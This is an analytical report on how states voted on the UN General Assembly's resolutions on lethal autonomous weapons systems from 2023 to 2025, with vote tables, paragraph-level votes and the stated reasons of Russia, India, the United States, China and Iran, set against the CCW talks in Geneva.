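# Voting patterns on UN General Assembly autonomous weapons resolutions, 2023 to 2025

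## What the three resolutions asked for and how the Assembly votes

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition, and delegations also use "autonomous weapons", a wider term. Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023) describes LAWS as engaging targets "with little or no human intervention". Much of the debate among governments is about the difference between little and no intervention.

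The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each December from 2023 to 2025. At least 152 states voted yes each time, and never more than six voted no. None of the three texts bans a weapon or opens treaty negotiations, so the totals do not measure support for either. All three rely on separate talks in Geneva.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

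Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with five protocols that each set rules for a type of weapon. Many supporters of a treaty on LAWS envision it as another protocol. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

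The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS in 2016, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025). The group matters now because of a mandate agreed in November 2023, between the committee vote and the final vote on the Assembly's first resolution. In its *Final report* (2023), the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW told the group to draft, again by consensus, "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element is a building block, such as a definition or a prohibition. The instrument could turn out to be a protocol, which binds the states that join it, or a political declaration, which creates no legal obligation. Because of the mandate's last four words, states that wanted a treaty and states that did not could accept the same text. Delegations were already reading it differently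 at the first session held under it, in March 2024, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024).

The group met for ten days a year. It was to finish its work, preferably before the end of 2025, and report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in November 2026. From 2024, its Dutch chair gathered the elements into a draft called the "rolling text" and revised it from session to session (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

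Procedure also requires consensus, and at that same November 2023 meeting the parties could not reach it to confirm their own rules of procedure. Magnus Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, followed the closed-door bargaining at the Review Conference three years later. He reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) that a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and at about half past three on the last morning "elaborate" replaced it. The parties then agreed to elaborate "an instrument" without settling its legal status.

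### Why the sponsors went to New York

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. A resolution of this kind passes if more states vote yes than no, regardless of how many abstain. The Assembly's disarmament resolutions are only recommendations, so they do not bind states.

Austria tabled the first draft in 2023 with a cross-regional group of co-sponsors, after consultations in Geneva and New York. Seventy states had delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons in 2022. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres joined the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross in calling for new law and urged states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. This history comes from *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 civil society organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

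In their texts, the sponsors based their case for using the Assembly on its membership. More than sixty UN members are outside the CCW, and in the 2024 preamble the Assembly reaffirmed its role in peace and security, citing its "near universal membership and wide substantive scope". Scope matters because the Geneva talks have concentrated on questions other than ethics and human rights. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) made the case more bluntly, asking for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The sponsors never used such pointed language in a resolution, and they endorsed the Geneva work in every text, so it is hard to tell from the wording alone how far they wanted to bypass the veto and how far they hoped to speed up the GGE.

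### From draft to resolution

A draft resolution goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and includes every member state. The committee holds a general debate, then holds thematic discussions, and finally acts on all drafts, according to the UN General Assembly's committee report for 2023.

One or more states table the draft, which receives a number beginning with "L", and others may add their names as co-sponsors. Austria and 20 other states tabled the 2025 draft on 14 October, and by the committee vote three weeks later it had 31 sponsors. The wording can change before the vote. The UN General Assembly's draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) listed international criminal law among the bodies of law that apply to these weapons, as the 2024 resolution had done, but the adopted text does not. The operative paragraphs did not change.

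| Resolution | Committee draft | Sponsors, including Austria | First Committee vote | Plenary vote | Operative paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | L.56 | 43 | 1 November 2023 | 22 December 2023 | 4 |
| 79/62 | L.77 | 27 | 5 November 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 12 |
| 80/57 | L.41 | 31 | 6 November 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 4 |

Sponsorship is a poor predictor of votes. The number of sponsors fell sharply between the first and second texts, while the number of yes votes rose. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands sponsored the 2023 draft and neither of the later ones, but all three voted yes in 2024.

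The committee adopts a draft without a vote unless a delegation asks for one. Any delegation can request a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice, and such requests are routine in disarmament. In early December 2023, the Assembly took up 61 First Committee texts and adopted only 21 of them without a vote, according to a United Nations press release. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that tracks the committee, lists Russia and Israel as requesting votes on LAWS in 2024. Its *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists requests from the United States, Iran and Russia in 2025.

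A state may also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph. This lets it object to that paragraph and still support the whole resolution, or put on record exactly what it dislikes. There were 19 such votes on the 2024 text and 11 on the 2025 text. UN shorthand labels the paragraphs of the preamble PP and the operative paragraphs, which carry the requests and decisions, OP. In the 2024 plenary, OP9, on the length and place of the New York consultations, drew 134 yes votes, against 166 for the resolution as a whole. Most of that drop reflects lower participation rather than dissent, since 26 fewer delegations took part in the paragraph vote. Abstentions rose only from 15 to 21, and the number of votes against stayed at three.

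A delegation may give a short explanation of vote before or after the vote. Rule 128 of the rules of procedure bars sponsors from explaining their votes, as the committee's chair reminded delegates at a meeting (UN General Assembly, 2023). Sponsors can make general statements instead, as Austria did for the co-sponsors in 2024.

The full Assembly then votes again, paragraph by paragraph where states have asked for it, and only this plenary vote adopts the resolution. It takes place several weeks after the first vote, so a government may have changed its mind or a delegation may be absent. The UN General Assembly's voting record for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists 15 abstentions and, separately, nine members that did not vote. One of the nine, Venezuela, co-sponsored the next year's draft, so not voting is not evidence of opposition.

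### What each text asked for

The first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), was mostly a request for views. The Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, "in particular through" the GGE. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report a year later. It also invited views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and put LAWS on its agenda for 2024.

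The Secretary-General's report appeared in 2024 as document A/79/88. The Assembly had ordered a substantive report reflecting the full range of views, with the submissions annexed, so states did not have to agree on its contents. In its second resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Assembly welcomed the high number of submissions and noted a "broadly shared view" that the world should deal with the matter "with utmost urgency".

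That second text is the longest of the three, and its main decision was to hold two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025 to discuss the report. The sponsors also included assurances about the GGE's work in Geneva. The consultations were to proceed "in full complementarity with" the GGE and, if possible, after one of its meetings, and the GGE's chair was invited to brief participants. The Assembly also encouraged states outside the CCW to join it or attend as observers, and called on the GGE to finish by the end of 2025 if it could.

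Ninety-six states, about half the UN's membership, attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* describes them as the first international meeting specifically on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York. Delegates discussed legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions in turn, following the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The GGE's chair introduced the newcomers to the CCW and urged them to take part in Geneva, according to the speech that the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

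The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), orders no further consultations and encourages "further exchanges" without fixing a place or date. Its most important paragraph, OP3, calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Neither earlier resolution uses the word "negotiations" in an operative paragraph. The phrase is weak, with no deadline and no commitment to a binding result, but it goes further than the GGE's mandate, which left the nature of the instrument open.

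The preamble, by contrast, became softer. In 2024 states had noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" of a binding instrument. In 2025 they noted his calls to "commence" them, added his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction", and dropped the sentence about the Assembly's near universal membership. Together, the changes make 80/57 firmer than its predecessor about the intended outcome of the talks but more deferential to Geneva as their venue. Its last paragraph put LAWS on the agenda for 2026, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* covers the vote that followed.

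The closest the resolutions come to a prohibition is a preamble paragraph in the 2024 and 2025 texts. It reaffirms that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. That paragraph restates existing law, and neither year's list of paragraph votes includes it. A state voting no was therefore opposing a report, two days of talks, a sentence about future negotiations, or the Assembly's involvement as such, rather than a ban. A yes vote did not necessarily mean support for a negotiating mandate. The United States voted for 79/62, although Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names it as the most notable of the few states whose vigorous opposition kept such a mandate out of that text.

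Campaigners complained every year that the resolutions asked for too little. In 2023 Stop Killer Robots welcomed the first resolution but regretted that it did not call for negotiations. In 2024 the coalition called the result "extremely disappointing" and blamed "a small number of highly-militarised states" for cutting the draft back, though it acknowledged that the main sponsors had taken care to support the GGE's mandate. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it again expressed disappointment and also objected to the lack of any further consultations.

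The complaint describes the texts accurately. The campaign's further claim, that most states clearly wanted negotiations urgently, is harder to judge. At the end of 2025, public declarations showed a majority for an eventual treaty but not for starting negotiations on the existing draft. Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring project, counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument, about two thirds of the UN. By the end of 2025, only 46 had publicly backed moving to negotiations on the basis of the GGE's rolling text, though some of the others may have wanted to negotiate from a different text or in a different forum. The number had risen to 76 by September 2026.

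## How each country voted and who changed position

Yes votes in the First Committee fell from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In the plenary, they rose from 152 to 166 and then fell to 164. Neither series is a good measure of support, because both depend heavily on how many delegations took part.

| Year | Stage | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote | Yes share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
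| 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 92.7% |
| 2023 | Plenary | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 | 91.0% |
| 2024 | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 91.0% |
| 2024 | Plenary | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 90.2% |
| 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | 24 | 92.3% |
| 2025 | Plenary | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 92.7% |

In the plenary, between 90 and 93 per cent of votes cast were in favour of each resolution from 2023 to 2025. Votes cast include abstentions but exclude states that did not vote.

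### Turnout and the rise from 152 to 166

The second resolution, in 2024, won 14 more plenary votes than the first, in 2023. The UN General Assembly's voting records show that the increase came from 17 states that had not voted on the first resolution but voted yes on the second, among them the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Malawi and Somalia. Among the states that voted in both years, support fell from 152 to 149, because seven moved from yes to abstention and only four moved to yes from a no or an abstention.

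Ten fewer members voted in the 2023 plenary, held at a resumed meeting on 22 December, than in committee seven weeks earlier. In 2024 and 2025, more states voted in the plenary than in committee.

Between 2024 and 2025, five states moved from abstention to yes and three withdrew their support. These changes alone would have raised the yes vote from 166 to 168, but it fell to 164 because 16 members did not vote, up from nine. In both years, the yes total moved in the opposite direction from the net change in positions.

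Cabo Verde, Tonga and Venezuela co-sponsored the 2025 draft but were among the countries that did not vote on it in committee, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

Opposition to the autonomous weapons resolutions was small by the standards of UN disarmament votes. On the day the Assembly adopted the third resolution, it also voted on a text demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. That vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and France and the United Kingdom voted no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Even the long-established resolution on the landmine treaty drew 19 abstentions, more than the autonomous weapons text did in any year.

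### The 26 states outside the majority

Twenty-six states voted no or abstained in at least one of the three plenary votes.

| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| Belarus | No | No | No |
| Burundi | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Estonia | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Fiji | Did not vote | Abstained | Yes* |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes |
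| Iran | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Latvia | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Lithuania | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Madagascar | Abstained | Yes | Yes or did not vote |
| Mali | No | Yes | Yes* |
| Nicaragua | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Niger | Abstained | Yes | Yes* |
| North Korea | Abstained | No | No |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Romania | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
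| Russia | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| South Sudan | Abstained | Did not vote | Yes or did not vote |
| Syria | Abstained | Abstained | Yes or did not vote |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Did not vote |
| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |

Some entries in the last column are uncertain because the United Nations press release lists only the states that voted no or abstained in 2025. An asterisk marks a state that voted yes in committee and is not on that list, so it either voted yes again or missed the plenary vote. Madagascar, South Sudan and Syria did not vote in committee and are not on the list either.

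Only six of the 26 countries cast the same vote every time. Belarus and Russia always voted no, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye always abstained. North Korea and Israel also never voted yes, but they switched from abstaining to voting no, North Korea in 2024 and Israel in 2025. Most of the other 18 voted yes at least once.

### Who moved

India voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second and voted for the third. No other state moved from no to yes by way of an abstention. Mali went from no to yes in one year. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third.

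The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists five no votes in committee that year: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. In the plenary, Mali still voted no, but Niger abstained, as did Madagascar and South Sudan, which had not abstained in committee. In 2024, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates all switched to yes, which accounts for that year's total.

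The seven states that left the majority in 2024 were Nicaragua and six countries in eastern Europe: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Estonia rejoined the majority in 2025, voting in committee for the whole text and for each of the 11 paragraphs put to a separate vote. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania also returned to voting for the whole text but abstained on several paragraphs, while Poland continued to abstain.

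On 6 November 2025, Ukraine supported paragraphs of a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, which it had co-sponsored. At the committee's next meeting, the same day, it did not vote on autonomous weapons, nor did it vote in the plenary. The voting lists do not show whether Ukraine was deliberately avoiding a choice or its delegates were simply absent.

Burundi is the only state whose opposition grew between the committee and plenary votes in 2025. It supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, abstained in committee on 6 November 2025 and voted no in the plenary on 1 December. In that plenary it also voted against the resolutions on AI in the military domain and AI in nuclear command systems, so the change was not confined to autonomous weapons. Argentina, which also supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, abstained in both 2025 votes.

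Between 2024 and 2025, the number of states voting no or abstaining in the plenary fell from 18 to 13, but the number voting no rose from three to six. Burundi, Israel and the United States voted no in the plenary for the first time, joining Belarus, North Korea and Russia, which had also voted no in 2024.

### Where the paragraph votes locate the dispute

The votes on individual paragraphs show in more detail what governments objected to. Reaching Critical Will published the totals for all 11 of these votes on the 2025 text, and the table lists five, starting with the most contested.

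| Paragraph | Subject | Plenary vote (yes-no-abstained) | Yes share | Against in committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP3 | Completing the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 138-5-14 | 87.9% | Argentina, Belarus, Israel, Russia, United States |
| PP10 | The Secretary-General's call for a treaty | 140-3-14 | 89.2% | Israel, Russia, United States |
| PP12 | The New York consultations | 141-1-15 | 89.8% | United States |
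| OP4 | Autonomous weapons on the 2026 agenda | 145-4-8 | 92.4% | Belarus, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| PP2 | Human rights law | 147-0-9 | 94.2% | None |

The other six paragraphs each received a yes share of between 92.9 and 94.9 per cent. As in 2024, fewer delegations took part in the paragraph votes than in the vote on the whole text (about 20 fewer this time), so the number of no votes and abstentions is a better guide than the yes totals. Nineteen states voted no or abstained on OP3, which concerns the prospect of negotiations, compared with 13 on the resolution as a whole and nine on the human rights paragraph.

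The names in the last column come from the committee stage. They are a good but not conclusive guide to how countries voted in the plenary. In nine of the 11 paragraph votes, the numbers against and abstaining were the same at both stages, and in the other two the plenary had one more abstention.

The United States and Russia cast the same vote on the whole text, but the United States objected to much less of it. In committee, it voted for seven of the 11 paragraphs, including the one on human rights law. It opposed the four that concern a possible treaty or the UN's handling of the subject (OP3, OP4, PP10 and PP12), and cast the only vote against PP12. Russia voted against five paragraphs and abstained on the other six.

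Eight states abstained on OP3 in committee but then voted for the resolution: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea. India also abstained on human rights law and on OP1, but voted for the paragraph on the Secretary-General's call for a treaty. The United Arab Emirates supported all 11 paragraphs.

Poland and Nicaragua abstained on the resolution even though both voted in committee for OP3, the negotiations paragraph, so objections to that paragraph do not explain every abstention. Poland did not support PP1, PP10, PP12 or OP4. Nicaragua voted for the treaty call and the agenda item but abstained on four preamble paragraphs, including those on human rights law and the consultations. North Korea voted against the resolution but abstained on OP3, and the only paragraph it voted against was the one on the agenda item.

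China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained on all 11 paragraphs and on the resolution as a whole, so it is not possible to tell from their votes whether they objected to particular wording. The same is true of Burundi, which did not take part in any of the paragraph votes in committee. Poland and Türkiye both appear in the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors for the 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain, so their abstentions on autonomous weapons cannot have come from a general objection to discussing military AI at the UN.

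In 2024 the main dispute was about the consultations. According to Reaching Critical Will's totals, between 21 and 24 states voted no or abstained in the plenary on each of the operative paragraphs OP7 to OP11, with the most on OP9. No other operative paragraph that year had more than 13 states voting no or abstaining. The consultations were over by the time of the third resolution, and the number voting no or abstaining on the paragraph about them fell to 16.

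### The 2026 committee vote

In 2026, 163 states voted for the next resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots. That is seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023. Changes in attendance alone can easily produce an increase of seven, so it is not evidence that any state changed its mind. The committee total is also an imprecise predictor of the plenary total, which had 12 fewer yes votes in 2023, five more in 2024 and eight more in 2025.

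## Why states voted against

Eight states voted no in at least one plenary vote. Four of them, Russia, India, Israel and the United States, explained their positions to the First Committee, and all four defended the CCW as the forum for dealing with autonomous weapons.

Support for the CCW cannot fully explain the votes against, because many states that voted yes also supported it. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea all spoke in favour of the CCW in 2023 and voted yes, according to the United Nations' official record, *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). Poland was satisfied that the draft tied the subject to the GGE. The opponents thought a resolution in New York would damage or duplicate the talks in Geneva, and they also objected to particular wording.

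### Russia's case

Russia voted no every year, and its list of objections grew. Its 2023 statement is in the official record, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) is the ministry's own English translation of the 2024 statement. The 2025 sources are automatic transcripts of two meetings, the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025) and *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), at which Russia made the same arguments in slightly different words.

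| Russia's claim | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing humanitarian law is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The CCW is the only proper forum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The text dwells on risks and ignores benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human rights and ethics get too much weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human rights law applies only in peacetime | No | No | Yes |
| The text mixes up "LAWS" and "autonomous weapons" | No | Yes | No |
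| The New York consultations add nothing | Not yet proposed | Yes | Yes |
| The text prejudges the outcome of the talks | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in OP3 |
| The text rewrites the GGE's mandate | No | No | Yes |
| NGOs should not take part on an equal footing | No | No | Yes |

The most basic of these claims is that states need no new law. In 2023 the Russian delegate told the committee that international humanitarian law "fully applies" to LAWS, and that Russia opposed any legally binding instrument on them. Russia was willing to discuss how to apply existing rules, but only in the GGE.

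The sponsors agree that existing law applies and affirmed this in every preamble. States disagree about whether general rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, give enough guidance for a weapon that selects its own targets. Australia took a middle position in 2023. It thought it was too early to negotiate a treaty but argued that states "can and must" first clarify how existing law applies. Russia had become a little less categorical by 2025, when it argued that states had not agreed on whether a treaty was advisable, though it still rejected what it calls artificial bans.

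In 2023 and 2024, Russia argued that human rights and ethical principles could not on their own justify restrictions on a type of weapon. In 2025 it argued that human rights law applies only in peacetime and that humanitarian law alone governs armed conflict. The International Court of Justice had already rejected that view in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still protects people in wartime. Even on Russia's reading, human rights law would cover an autonomous weapon that police or border guards used outside a war. Russia abstained on the human rights paragraph rather than voting against it.

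Russia argues that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators and make errors less likely. In 2023 it referred to presentations in the GGE that had shown their value for defence, against terrorists and against mines, but gave no details. The sponsors listed miscalculation among the dangers of these weapons in 2024 and 2025, whereas Russia expects the weapons to reduce it. Neither side offered the committee evidence. South Korea also asked for a balance between benefits and risks in 2023, but it voted yes.

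In 2025 Russia called it counterproductive for academics, campaigners and companies to join the discussion on an equal footing with states. It had not given that reason in 2023, but that year it voted, with only Belarus and Mali, against the paragraph inviting such groups to submit views for the Secretary-General's report. An invitation to submit views falls well short of equal standing. Brazil, which chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, also pointed out to the committee that NGOs take an active part in the GGE, so Russia's objection would apply to its preferred forum too.

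Russia's main new objection in 2025 was to OP3, the paragraph on future negotiations. It accused the sponsors of repeating only the parts of the GGE's mandate that suited them, and of rewriting the mandate to make negotiations the goal. Israel also complained of prejudgement.

This argument has some merit, since the mandate does not commit anyone to negotiate, yet OP3 is worded as if negotiations will follow. However, OP3 leaves the nature of the instrument open, because negotiations can produce a political declaration as well as a treaty. The Assembly also cannot change the mandate, since that power rests with the CCW's parties alone.

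### States that gave little or no reason

The United Nations' detailed meeting summary, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), reports no explanation of the vote on that resolution from Belarus, Mali, Niger or North Korea. Belarus and North Korea also did not explain their votes when the committee adopted the 2025 draft.

Belarus came closest to giving a reason on the day of the 2025 committee vote, when it explained why it would abstain on a different resolution, on AI in the military domain. It said that the draft lacked clear definitions and that states should use existing bodies such as the GGE and the UN Disarmament Commission, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The preference for existing bodies resembles Russia's forum argument. But these objections led Belarus only to abstain on military AI, so they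 do not explain why it voted no on LAWS.

The only evidence of North Korea's reasons is how it voted on individual paragraphs. In 2023 it opposed two preamble paragraphs, one about a Human Rights Council resolution and the other about international and regional conferences, and abstained on the paragraph putting LAWS on the next year's agenda. By 2025 the agenda paragraph was the only one it voted against. It may have come to object mainly to the Assembly taking up the subject every year, but it did not tell the committee this.

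Mali and Belarus voted against the same four paragraphs as Russia in 2023: those on the Human Rights Council, the conferences, the invitation to NGOs and others, and the 2024 agenda. Niger opposed none of the paragraphs put to a separate vote but voted against the draft as a whole. These votes show which wording the three governments disliked, but not why. Mali and Niger voted yes a year later. Burundi said nothing about LAWS at the meeting where it abstained in November 2025, and its reasons for voting no in December are unknown.

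### India's move from no to yes

India changed its vote twice in three years, but its view of the proper forum stayed the same. In 2023 it told the committee that the CCW was the appropriate forum because it could balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns. India wanted the GGE to build on its existing work, especially on definitions, and argued that parallel mandates and processes duplicated effort and resources.

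India also objected to the wording. It cast the only vote against each of two paragraphs, one affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons, and the other on dangers such as an arms race. Russia abstained on both.

A year later India abstained on the whole text. *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024) repeats the point about duplication and gives it as the reason for abstaining on OP7 and OP9. India voted against PP2 because it considers human rights law and international criminal law outside the First Committee's subject matter. It also voted against PP4, objecting to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement".

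Concern about duplication does not explain why India softened its vote in 2024. The 2023 resolution asked only for a report, while the 2024 one set up two days of talks in New York. If duplication had been India's main concern, it would have had more reason to vote no in 2024.

India moved to a yes vote in 2025. In *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025), its Permanent Mission to the UN said the co-sponsors had made efforts "to accommodate our concerns". India did not name those concerns, but two changes match its earlier complaints. The new text ordered no further consultations, and the sponsors removed international criminal law from the list of applicable law.

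The second change was missing from the circulated draft, which still listed criminal law. On 4 November, Austria told the committee that preambular paragraphs 2 and 4 (PP2 and PP4) contained editorial mistakes, and the chair postponed the vote. Two days later, the committee's secretary read out corrected paragraphs without the reference to criminal law. India then abstained on PP2, objecting only to the reference to human rights law, and its statement no longer warned about duplication.

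India still had reservations. It called the CCW the appropriate forum and recalled that the GGE was to proceed by consensus and without prejudging the nature of an instrument. It abstained on OP3 without giving a reason, but that reminder suggests a worry similar to Russia's, although the two governments drew different conclusions about the whole text.

### The United States in 2025

The United States supported the first two resolutions, but with reservations that later became grounds for voting no. In 2023 its delegate welcomed the Secretary-General's report as a contribution to the GGE's work, but said the United States did not support "the creation of a parallel process" and thought it too early to negotiate a treaty. It and six allies preferred draft articles setting out how existing humanitarian law applies.

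In 2025 the delegation explained its no vote on 4 November, two days before the postponed vote took place. The United Nations transcript of that meeting contains these objections:

- The wording of PP7 and OP3 did not reflect what states had agreed in the CCW.
- The resolution endorsed the New York consultations, which the United States had found unhelpful.
- The Assembly would return to the subject in 2026, while the CCW process was still under way and before anyone knew the outcome of its Review Conference.

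The complaint about OP3 best explains the change, because the reference to future negotiations was new. The complaint about the consultations is weaker, because the United States had voted for the resolution that ordered them. It could still judge them a failure afterwards, but the 2025 text did not order any more. The timing argument has some force, since a debate in New York could distract delegations in the months when the GGE most needed compromise, but putting LAWS on the agenda only committed states to discuss them.

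The no vote also came as the United States took a harder line on other disarmament measures. A new administration had taken office in January 2025, between the second yes vote and the no vote. In the same committee session, the United States moved from abstaining to voting against the resolution on the cluster munitions treaty. It also voted against the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, complaining that years of meetings had achieved little, and criticised plans for a special session on disarmament as costly and ineffective, according to the United Nations transcript of 6 November. The delegation did not mention its earlier yes votes when explaining its vote on LAWS. It is therefore uncertain how much of the change came from the new wording and how much from the new government's view of UN meetings.

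### Testing the forum argument

Russia warned every year that a resolution in New York would undermine the GGE. The texts give little reason to expect this, since the sponsors endorsed the GGE each time and the consultations took only a fraction of the time the GGE meets each year.

The resolutions did not visibly harm the GGE's work. On 1 November 2023, Russia accused the sponsors of undermining the GGE, but later that month the CCW's parties, including Russia, agreed on the group's new mandate. China and Israel criticised the 2025 draft, but six months after the consultations they also told the committee that the GGE was making progress. In September 2026, the GGE agreed on a text. It might have done so without the resolutions, so the agreement does not prove that they helped, but it is evidence against the prediction that they would do harm.

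Russia's milder claim is that the consultations were redundant. In 2025, speaking about military AI, it complained that a limited number of states had used the consultations to repeat well-known positions. Ninety-six states attended, so "limited" is a matter of judgement. Russia also argues that states outside the CCW can already join the GGE's discussions. Brazil agreed that observers play an active part in the GGE but voted for the 2023 draft because the group "might benefit from fresher views coming from a wider audience".

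It is hard to judge whether the CCW can produce any rules by consensus. In 2023, Egypt blamed the slow pace on states that resisted new rules because they believed they could keep "absolute dominance" in the technology. At the Review Conference of November 2026, by Løvold's account, Russia rejected the majority's proposal to negotiate a binding protocol, and the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

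Defenders of the CCW can call this progress by consensus. None of the military powers in the GGE blocked the September text, and Russia, which had objected to "artificial deadlines" in 2024, accepted a target date two years later. On this view, the talks move slowly because they include the states whose agreement matters most, since a treaty would not restrain military powers that refused to join it.

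Campaigners see Russia's opposition as obstruction. Russia declared in 2023 that it opposed any binding instrument, and it insists on keeping talks in the CCW, the one forum where it can block one. Campaigners also blame other states. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* suggested in 2024 that France, the United Kingdom and the United States were trying to keep autonomous weapons in the CCW's "same stagnant debate" by watering down the resolution. Løvold, who advocates a treaty, says in his title that Russia and the United States blocked legal rules at the Review Conference.

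Both readings are consistent with the parties reaching an agreement that was weaker than most of them wanted. At the Review Conference in November 2026, however, Russia refused the majority's proposal even though it would have kept the negotiations inside the CCW, under the consensus rule that Russia defends. Russia was therefore objecting to negotiating a treaty, wherever the talks took place.

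## Why states abstained, and whether the stated reasons explain the votes

China and Iran gave reasons for their abstentions, but Saudi Arabia did not explain its abstentions in 2024 or 2025. Türkiye abstained in 2025 after joining a statement that thanked the sponsors. States that voted yes also gave most of the reasons that abstaining states gave.

### China and Iran: what counts as an autonomous weapon

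China and Iran object to the resolutions' wording. The title refers to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but the sponsors often left out "lethal" in the text. In the 2025 preamble they omitted it when affirming that international law applies and when listing dangers such as an arms race. Iran told the committee that widening the term in this way "gives rise to serious concerns", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 November 2025. Two days later China complained that the draft "continues to overlook the core element of lethality".

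The complaint about wording is accurate, but it matters more in some paragraphs than in others. Few governments would deny that international law covers every weapon, autonomous or not. The paragraph on dangers is more contentious because the wider term can include the ship-mounted guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles without an operator choosing each target.

The lack of agreed terms is also real. The *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (World Federation of United Nations Associations, 2025) reprints the Secretary-General's 2024 report for student delegates, and the report's summary of national submissions starts with definitions and characterisations.

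China's own definition is far narrower than most. In a working paper for the GGE in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and gave the unacceptable ones five characteristics:

- They carry a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
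- They learn from their surroundings and develop beyond what humans expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, as is usually assumed, hardly any real weapon qualifies, because armies have little use for a weapon they cannot stop and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China would then accept a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, as long as its operator could recall it and it complied with humanitarian law.

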